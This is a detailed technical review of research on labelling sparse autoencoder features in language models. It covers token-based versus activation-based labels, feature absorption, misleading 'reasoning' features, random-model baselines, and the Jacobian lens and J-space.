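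Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results on the output test are more mixed than their conclusion that the two token-based methods do best. Both methods clearly outperformed labels from activating text for Gemma's residual stream and for the neurons. For Llama's residual stream, labels from activating text beat vocabulary projection by more than 7 points and tied with token change. For GPT-2's residual stream, the differences among the three were within the margin of error. The evidence for using promoted tokens is strongest for the MLP features of Gemma and GPT-2, where labels from activating text did barely better than chance, so a person using them to choose which feature to turn up would have almost no idea what the model would do.

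If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, even a score of 56.5% means that it recognised them for only about 35% of the features. The best score for Gemma, 66.9%, means about half. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, which the researchers describe as fairly noisy. Like Paulo and colleagues, they also limited how far they turned each feature up, to keep the text readable.

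Six graduate students also rated labels for 100 of the Gemma features. Activating text again did better for input, vocabulary projection did better for output, and the combination did best for both. The advantage of vocabulary projection was smaller than in the automated test, possibly because people find it hard to spot a slight change of theme across a dozen texts.

Vocabulary projection did worst on the output test in early layers and improved towards the end of the model, as one would expect from the problems with the logit lens. Many later layers transform what an early-layer feature writes, and most of the feature's effect on the output passes through them.

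### Combining the two kinds of evidence

In every row of the table, labels from an explainer that saw all three kinds of evidence did better on the input test than labels from activating text alone. Information about the output may help predict the input because promoted tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the labels may also do better because they are longer and more detailed, which gives Gemini a better chance of writing at least one token that activates the feature. That would raise the test score more than it would improve the label. Joining three separate labels usually worked better on the output test but worse on the input test.

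One method, Choi and colleagues' pipeline for the Llama neurons, beat the combination on the input test. It writes several labels from activating text and keeps the one with the best simulation score. Its labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time but the output test only 39.0% of the time, so choosing labels by how well they predict activation did little to help them describe the output.

Some pipelines now routinely use both activating text and promoted tokens. Neuronpedia has two labels for a feature in layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B. The label based on activating text is "instances of the word 'ultimate'", and the label from a method that appears to add the promoted tokens is "ultimate followed by a noun". The second label includes what comes next, but it came from a different explainer model, which may also account for the change.

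### When a feature reads one thing and writes another

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition but promotes words about war. An explainer given only the activating text would label it something like "business competition", but amplifying the feature to make the model discuss business would produce text about war instead. The label would be "war" if the explainer had only the promoted tokens, and someone using the feature to find passages about war would mostly find articles about companies. Together, the activating text and promoted tokens suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

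To see how often the two sides differ, the researchers compared labels from activating text and from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma features, half from MLPs and half from the residual stream. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation between the two labels | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both describe genres of storytelling |
| Composition: two aspects of one feature | 23% | Active on political events and milestones; promotes days, weeks and months |
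| Abstraction: the promoted tokens show a broader idea | 23% | Promotes words about birdwatching in general |
| Different: no clear relation | 13% | Active on notable places and organisations; promotes words about self-reflection and purpose |

So the labels differed in some way for 59% of the features, a smaller share than Liu, Li and colleagues found for the same model. Both studies counted only features whose two labels had passed a test, so bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. The line between the groups is a matter of judgement, though. A reader could decide that political events and dates are unrelated, or that they are much the same.

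The two labels can differ and both be correct. A model turns the text it has read into a prediction of the next token, and a feature partway through that process may respond to one subject and promote tokens related to another.

### Finding text for features that never activate

Promoted tokens can also help with dead features, which have no activating text to base a label on. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs are dead on Neuronpedia's corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labelled 1,850 of them using their promoted and suppressed tokens. Gemini wrote 150 sentences per feature from these labels, and the researchers made another 1,450 prompts by combining the tokens at random. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

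The researchers revived 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9.1% of the MLP features. One revived feature, from layer 23, promotes tokens about games and players. It activated on a sentence about player agency and branching narratives, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about games, football and bowling. Its input, promoted tokens and effect on the model's writing all match.

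Most revivals are weaker evidence. In 73% of them, the prompt that worked was a single token after the marker that opens every text, and only 12% involved one of Gemini's sentences. A lone token at the start of a text is an unusual input, and with 1,600 attempts per feature, some prompts might activate the feature by chance. The researchers don't report how many features random tokens from the whole vocabulary would have revived. The result does show, as Paulo and colleagues also found, that many features are inactive only because the corpus lacks text that activates them.

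### Features that the vocabulary can't express

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that both of their methods can describe a feature only if tokens from the vocabulary can express it. They give the example of positional features, which respond to a token's position in the text rather than its content, and no group of tokens means "about 200 tokens from the start".

Vocabulary projection produces a list of tokens even for a feature that has nothing to do with particular tokens, because some tokens score higher than others along any direction. The explainer's instructions are to find a theme that the most relevant tokens share and to ignore the rest as noise, with no option to answer that there is no theme. Such a feature can therefore end up with a label that looks as specific as any other.

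## Where token-based labels mislead in ordinary language models

A label can mislead because it describes a feature badly, which a better label can fix. It can also mislead because the feature itself doesn't match any simple idea, for example because it doesn't activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. Rewriting the label then makes it more accurate, but doesn't make the feature a reliable detector. In ordinary language models, researchers can often tell these faults apart by writing new text and checking whether the feature activates on it.

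### Labels that cover too much

Neuronpedia labelled one feature as being about web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that text written from this label did not activate the feature at all, because the feature responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled as being about third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fits the passages that activate the feature, because "Hates" is such a verb, but those passages can't show that other verbs have no effect. Both examples come from a paper that presents a better explainer model, so they show how wrong a label can be but not how often labels are this wrong.

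Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) say in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic labels are generally too broad. They test labels on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the Dart feature, these might be passages of JavaScript, which a scorer using the web development label would wrongly pick. Labels improved when the explainer model described a feature in separate components, to allow for several meanings, and repeatedly revised the description. Random inactive passages are still common in tests, though. Van der Ben and colleagues used them, as does *DECODE* (2026).

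The problem is older than SAEs. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. The passages that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest one simple meaning in one corpus and a different meaning in another. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has since applied the term to SAE features.

### "Reasoning" features that follow a few phrases

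Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several research groups have looked for features that represent this reasoning by finding those that are more active on chains of thought than on other text. But chains of thought contain characteristic phrases, such as "wait" and "first, I need to", so this method would also select features that respond only to those phrases.

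Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested how often this happens. The study also appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. The researchers took 1,000 texts from a set of chains of thought and 1,000 from a general collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by

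d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / standard deviation

and kept the top 100 as candidates. They did this for several models and layers, using one set of chains of thought about hard maths problems and another about general questions.

They then found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. For example, they put three tokens at the start of a 64-token passage, or scattered them through it. They tried eight such methods on 500 passages, compared the activations with those on 500 unmodified passages, and kept the method with the largest effect. By convention, an increase is large if d is at least 0.8 and small if d is between 0.2 and 0.5. Each cell below gives the percentage of candidates with at least a small increase, then the percentage with a large one.

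| Model and layer | Candidates from maths problems | Candidates from general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 45 / 23 | 56 / 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 90 / 63 | 78 / 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 77 / 46 | 59 / 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 83 / 37 | 67 / 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 46 / 8 | 43 / 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 56 / 2 | 43 / 1 |

In the study's main result, inserting a few tokens activated 45% to 90% of candidates. That range includes small effects and comes from the first three models, which the researchers tested most thoroughly. For the two Gemma 2 models, hardly any of the effects were large. The researchers compared the results with unmodified text, so some of the increase may come from inserting out-of-place tokens of any kind. The effect can still be substantial. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the inserted tokens raised the candidates'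 mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the mean of 558 on real reasoning text.

The candidate features that did not respond to inserted tokens went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects and wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its highest activation on those passages, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

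None of the 248 features tested in the main models or the 117 tested in the other three counted as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on a calculation of how many stickers Jane has left, which begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers". It was also active on "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply". It was inactive when Gemini reworded the sticker passage without "I" and "need to". The feature seems to detect first-person phrasing that announces steps, whether or not the steps involve reasoning.

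This test is very strict, because a feature passes only if a strong model repeatedly tries and fails to find exceptions. It would help to know whether a feature with a well-supported label, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would pass. Some paraphrases also removed more than the wording. For the same feature, Gemini turned a first-person account of choosing a topic into a plain statement about trends in generative AI, which arguably contains no reasoning to detect. The counterexamples without reasoning are therefore more convincing evidence than the paraphrases.

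Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three candidates in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On AIME, a maths competition, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two features and did not change for the third. They call these changes minimal in their abstract, but several are large. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, well above 13.6%, so the amplification probably disrupted the model's answers in general. As they acknowledge, such results can't settle whether a feature represents reasoning.

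In these cases the label "reasoning" is wrong, and "first-person planning phrases" would be more accurate. Relabelling the features would not produce a feature for reasoning, but the study doesn't show that the models lack a representation of it. It could be spread over many features, or one feature could respond to both the phrases and some part of the reasoning.

### Features that are inactive where their label applies

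A feature can also fail to activate on text that clearly fits its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined features for the first letter of a word, because the correct letter is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and looked at the residual stream at the word itself.

In layer 3, feature 6510 is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 is active on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

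To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. On "short", ablating feature 1085 changed this difference far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The feature for "short" was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the feature for S would normally supply, which the researchers call feature absorption.

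The cause is the sparsity constraint. Because "short" starts with S, an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would need both to be active whenever the model reads the word. A single feature whose decoder direction combines the two gives the same reconstruction. If the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the separate features have a total activation of 2, while the single feature needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.4. A penalty on activations therefore favours the single feature.

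Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when the second direction occurred only with the first, the SAE's first feature switched off whenever the second direction was present, and its second feature output both directions. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it.

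Neither kind of token evidence easily reveals the problem. All the passages that activate feature 6510 support the label "starts with S", and a test would expose the gap only if it included "short". The passages that activate feature 1085 support the label "the word short", which describes the input correctly but omits that the feature also adds information about the first letter. This matters little for a spelling feature, but it would matter more for a feature used to monitor deception, because a particular kind of deception could have its own feature and leave the main one inactive.

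*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a way to find such gaps without using a label. A language model reads a feature's activating examples and writes similar text, and the researchers check whether the feature activates on it. If the feature often fails to activate, a bad label can't be the reason. However, the new text has to be similar in the right way. For feature 6510, new sentences about snakes and sailors would miss the gap at "short".

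### High scores from models that have learned nothing

A label may be correct even if it reflects nothing the model has learned. Features from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model with shuffled weights had already received high simulation scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) ran a broader version of this check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

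They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of random model. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding. The third was the original model before any training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so even two occurrences of "the" got unrelated vectors.

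Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label helps a scorer recognise the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

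A random model can produce such features because it still receives real text. It has a fixed vector for each token, and its layers change that vector in a consistent way. If the input vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not which ones are active, so an SAE can still find them. A label such as "the word 'return'" may be accurate for a feature of a random model. The label's score shows that the SAE can pick out a pattern in the text, but that pattern need not come from anything the model learned.

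Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They measured the spread as entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all tokens, where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each token. Entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and 3 for one that is equally active on eight. The average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as it should if later features are more abstract, but it was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way. Publishing this number beside a labelling score would help show whether a good score comes from a single-token feature, although a feature can respond to many tokens without being abstract.

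Heap and colleagues criticise the use of average scores as evidence that SAEs have found meaningful structure in a trained model. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest, and they cite earlier work on models trained on chess games, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

Later work has added to this criticism. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the language model, and these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests and that the others are noisier than the field assumes.

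### Why SAEs learn so many surface features

Most SAEs train on the vector at one token position at a time. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue in *Tokenized SAEs* that this encourages features for single tokens and short phrases, because a few of these make up much of the training data. Many short token sequences are over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. Training reduces the average error, and a feature that rebuilds the vector for a common phrase lowers that error more than a feature for a rare idea does.

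The vector at a position also depends heavily on the last few tokens, even in later layers. Dooms and Wilhelm found that giving GPT-2 small only the last three tokens was generally enough to closely approximate the vectors it produced from full passages. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for this model mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

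Ma and colleagues give a second reason, based on the sparsity constraint. Suppose that reasoning text always adds a direction for "wait" with strength 1. The reasoning also adds a total strength of 1, but it is spread differently each time over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 each. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.3 from every strength, and sets anything smaller to zero, leaves "wait" at 0.7. It removes nearly all the rest, because only strengths more than three times the typical size remain above zero. This model is simplified, because the SAE already has exactly the right directions, but it shows how an SAE could keep a feature for "wait" while losing the reasoning that accompanies the word.

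If SAEs spend their features on rebuilding tokens, one remedy is to do that job separately. Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized SAE has a table with one learned vector per token, and adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec + table(token)

The features then only need to supply what the token alone doesn't explain. In GPT-2 small, these SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features were strongly active on any single token. The researchers also rated 20 features from each SAE, without knowing which SAE they came from, from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table, but 20 features is a very small sample.

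Another remedy is to train on longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors of Qwen3.5-9B over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE to rebuild each average. They then checked 1,000 randomly chosen features. For 34.8% of them, at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a meaning that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE trained on the same text. Averaging still preserves some wording, so they also trained an SAE to predict the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document, since neighbouring passages often share a subject but not the same words. This SAE was the best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common.

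The word "wait" is an unreliable sign of backtracking. It also appears in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance", and a model can backtrack without it by describing a blocked route and deciding to try another. When Wang and colleagues removed such cue words from reasoning text, the SAE trained to rebuild averages still detected 66% of the backtracking, compared with under 5% for two SAEs trained on single positions. These recall figures don't count false alarms, but the gap suggests that the earlier failures were partly due to how the SAEs were trained, and not only to their labels. However, a feature trained on averages describes a whole passage, so its activation can't show at which token the model changed course.

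## How much of a language model's computation is tied to tokens

Token-based labels are most useful for features with a clear link to particular tokens, so their usefulness depends on how much of a model's computation has such a link. Two studies measured this in different ways. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted the SAE features that point clearly to a coherent group of tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that stands for words the model could say, then tested what the model could do without it.

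### Counting the features that point to tokens

Liu and Deng worked from the weights of the model and the SAE, without running any text. For each feature, they gave every token in the vocabulary two scores:

input score = encoder direction · token's embedding

output score = normalised decoder direction · token's unembedding vector

The dot denotes a dot product, the same operation that produces a logit. A token adds its embedding to the residual stream, so the input score estimates how strongly the token activates the feature. The output score estimates how much the feature promotes the token, and is the same as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' vocabulary projection.

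To find the features whose ten highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group, Liu and Deng tried 23 measures and kept three:

- The ten tokens should have similar spellings, so that few single-character changes turn one into another, as with "http" and "https".
- Their embeddings should point in similar directions, which suggests that the model treats the tokens as related.
- Among the top 100 tokens, a few should score far above the rest. The researchers measured this as entropy, which is low when the scores are concentrated.

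A feature that passes all three tests is token-aligned. One such feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes words for "your" in several languages.

Averaged over all layers, 24.01% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% of those in Gemma 2 9B passed on their output scores. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs, so they don't show that a quarter of what Gemma represents is about tokens. None of the three measures has a natural dividing line, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Half of that layer's features therefore pass each test, and between 0% and 50% must pass all three, whatever the features are like.

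The pattern across layers is more reliable. When the researchers moved the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the ranking of layers by output score hardly changed (its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.95). For input scores, the correlation fell as low as 0.72. Llama 3 70B also judged samples of the features without being shown their scores, and its judgements matched the test results for roughly nine features in ten.

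Because this count relies on a spelling test, it probably misses some features that would be easy to label from their promoted tokens. For example, a feature that promotes "spaniel", "terrier" and "poodle" has an obvious theme, but it might fail the test because the words are spelled so differently.

### Early, middle and late layers

In both Gemma models, the share of token-aligned features is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, almost no early features pass on output scores, but more than 50% do in the final layer. On input scores, the share is very high at first and negligible after the first third of the model. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of features pass on either score.

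This is probably because Gemma uses the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding, while Llama uses separate ones. Suppose an early feature activates on the word "ice" and has a decoder direction close to that word's embedding. In Gemma, that direction also raises the logit of "ice", so the feature appears to promote the same word it activates on. A list of promoted tokens for an early Gemma feature may therefore describe the feature's input.

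Liu and Deng then tested whether the output scores predict features' effects in real runs. They took 100 token-aligned features from each of several layers and ablated each one on the passage where it was most active. For comparison, they ablated a feature that was active at the same position and wrote a vector of similar size, but was not token-aligned. Ablating the token-aligned feature changed the logit of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. This confirms that the scores predict a real effect on particular tokens. It doesn't show that the other features matter less, because they may affect the model in ways a single logit doesn't capture.

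### Features that steer attention

A feature can change which positions the next layer draws information from without promoting any token. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which sets how much each position draws on the positions before it. A head multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix to get a query, which represents the information to look for, and by another to get a key, which represents the information available at that position. The product of a query and a key is the score for that pair of positions, and the head converts each position's scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%.

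In the toy model from earlier, the unembedding ignored the third number in the residual stream. A feature that wrote only to this number would promote none of the four tokens. But if a head's query matrix used the number, the feature would change which earlier words the head attended to.

Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer, then calculated how much each feature would attend to every other. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten features. A feature was a key hub if the ten features that attended to it most gave it, on average, more than 25% of their attention. Both kinds appeared in every layer of all three models.

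This calculation treats each feature as if it were the only one active at its position, though in practice dozens are active together. Ablations on real text still supported the calculation. Removing a query specialist typically changed attention at its position at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature did. For key hubs, the typical ratio was between 9 and 37.

In the Gemma models, features that were not token-aligned tended to have higher attention scores, although the two groups' scores overlapped considerably. In the early layers of Llama, the features that recognise input tokens could have the higher scores. A feature can therefore be tied to a token and also steer attention, so a label such as "ice" can be correct but leave out part of what the feature does.

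### The Jacobian lens

Liu and Deng's scores follow a feature either straight to the tokens or one layer ahead. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to include the effect of all later layers. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. The later layers pass the change on, so the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′, changes by approximately

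change in h_(final,t′) ≈ (∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) δ

The term in brackets is a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. The Jacobian varies from text to text, so the researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 passages to get a single matrix for each layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

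The Jacobian lens multiplies an intermediate vector by this matrix, then applies the model's normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens does the same without the matrix.

In the earlier example, the direct calculation missed most of the toy feature's effect on "tax" because the last layer adds the third number of the residual stream to the second. That layer's Jacobian turns the decoder direction (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) into (0.9, 0.5, 0.4), so the Jacobian lens gives "tax" the correct score of 1.0 instead of the direct calculation's 0.2.

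Now suppose the last layer makes this addition in only half of all texts. The averaged Jacobian gives "tax" a score of 0.6, but the true effect in any one text is either 0.2 or 1.0. Gurnee and colleagues average to find what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than how the model uses it in one passage. As a result, the lens may be wrong about any particular run.

The Jacobian lens often finds unspoken steps earlier than the logit lens does. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens had "spiders" among its top tokens by layer 21, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens also usually gives noise in roughly the first third of a model. It is unclear whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into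 words, or whether the lens can't read what they hold.

### The J-space

At each layer, the Jacobian lens gives every token its own direction in the residual stream, called a lens vector. There are more tokens than residual stream dimensions, so with enough lens vectors one could rebuild almost any activation, whether or not it had anything to do with words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all weighted sums of at most k lens vectors, with no negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. This is much like an SAE whose decoder directions come from the vocabulary instead of from training.

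Any activation then splits into the nearest vector in the J-space and a remainder. To measure the size of the J-space part, the researchers added lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they typically reached this point at about 25 vectors. These vectors explained at most about 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

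Twenty-five lens vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read the word "shark", the lens also gave "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at once across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that the active lens vectors may describe different aspects of one situation.

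### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers next tested which part of an activation the model uses. In one experiment, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. If Claude was about to say "soccer", for example, the researchers replaced the activation's component along the lens vector for "soccer" with an equal component along the one for "rugby". The new word was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

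This might work because lens vectors are chosen for their effect on the model's output. The researchers therefore obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space part of these vectors held only 6% to 7% of their variance. The researchers then swapped concepts using the J-space part and the rest separately.

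A second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also made separate vectors for the middle step, using prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, and again split them into two parts. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance.

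| What the researchers swapped | New item in top five answers | New answer to the two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The first experiment overstates the contrast between the two parts as they occur in the model, because the researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size. The J-space part has 6% to 7% of the variance, so its length is only about a quarter of the full vector's. Scaling made it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the model. The result does show that directions in the J-space have far more effect for their size than directions in the remainder.

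The second experiment is more relevant to reasoning because the swapped word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The remainder alone changed 28% of answers, but only 6% when the researchers stopped it from altering the concept's J-space part. Most of its influence therefore seems to come from later layers turning it into something word-like. Explaining where the model's representation of a spider came from would still require looking at the remainder.

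In a test where the same swap had to work for several questions about a concept, 42 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 swaps between numbers did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with two colleagues. They had some success with naming tasks and with concepts shared between languages, but not with arithmetic or planned rhymes. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so their test didn't show that the model used the middle step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, and that experimenter error or the weaker model may explain the other failures. In Claude, swapping the middle step took effect in earlier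 layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes the middle step first.

### SAE features inside and outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also asked how many SAE features belong to the J-space. They applied the Jacobian lens to each feature's decoder direction and measured how sharply the resulting token scores peaked, using a statistic called excess kurtosis. If s is the score for one token, this is

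κ = average of [((s − mean) / standard deviation)⁴] − 3

κ is 0 for a bell curve and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. A feature with a high κ could simply make the model output a particular word next. The researchers set aside any such feature if the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens in more than 10% of its strongest activations.

The remaining J-space features made up at most about 15% of the SAE's features in any layer. One, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", has a κ of 20.9. Its top lens tokens are forms of the word "limit", and it is active on phrases that express the same idea, such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", even though the model isn't about to output "limit" there.

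Most features with a low κ deal with syntax or formatting. Examples include features for the variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. Their top lens tokens are unrelated to these contexts, so an explainer model that saw only those tokens would write a wrong label, but the activating text makes the features easy to describe. Promoted tokens are therefore a poor source of labels for features outside the J-space, though the input text may be a good one.

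This test, like Liu and Deng's tests, misses some features that tokens can describe. For example, Bloom and Lin's feature for tokens without a leading space slightly promotes thousands of tokens, so its scores probably wouldn't peak sharply.

The two studies also seem to disagree about the middle layers. Liu and Deng found the fewest token-aligned features there in Gemma, but in Claude the share of J-space features begins to rise about a third of the way through the model. Differences between the models and SAEs may fully explain this. But Liu and Deng's output score applies the unembedding directly, as the logit lens does, so it can miss words that a feature promotes only through later layers. Applying the Jacobian lens to the same Gemma features would show how much of the drop in the middle layers is due to the method.

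### What the model loses when the J-space is suppressed

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers, and removed the activation's component along each. They left out vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer.

At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on translation, summarising, trivia, analogies, decoding a cipher and writing sonnets fell well below those of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, picking the odd word out, or finding an answer in a passage. On maths problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out a chain of thought than when it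 answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps replacing ones that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

They describe the J-space as necessary for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing. However, the tasks on which the model still performed well also let it choose from a few possible answers or copy one from the text, while those on which it did worse required it to come up with its own words. Removing lens vectors might make it harder to come up with words even when little reasoning is needed, as in a trivia question. The results for written chains of thought count against this explanation, because those also require the model to produce many new words.

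An experiment with Spanish text provides better evidence for the researchers' view. They replaced the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a question about a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks require the model to produce new words, but only the first used the word-like representation of the language.

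A test involving line length gave a similar result. Claude could continue a passage and break its lines in the right place without any number tokens appearing in the lens. When asked how long a line was, Claude represented the number in the J-space, and swapping that number for another changed its answer. Whether tokens describe a piece of information can therefore depend on what the model has to do with it.

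### Variance, number of features and causal importance

Token-based labels may miss most of what a model does. At most 10% of the variance and 15% of the features belong to the J-space, and even Liu and Deng's higher figure is about a quarter. The labels may still reach the part that matters most, because the small word-like share carries the steps of deliberate reasoning. Both conclusions can fit the same data, because variance, number of features and causal importance are different quantities.

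Variance measures how much the numbers in a vector change from one text to another. Suppose the first number in the toy model ranges from −1 to 1 and the third from −10 to 10. The third then accounts for about 99% of their combined variance, but changing it has no effect on the logits. *J-Space* points out that 10% of the variance is not the same as 10% of the dimensions or 10% of the information.

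The number of features depends partly on the SAE. A larger one might split a feature for dogs into dozens for breeds, or add thousands for common phrases, and either would change the percentages even though the model hadn't changed. A count also gives the same weight to a feature that is active on every page and one that is almost never active. Claude's J-space features were stronger than average when active, but in many layers they were active less often.

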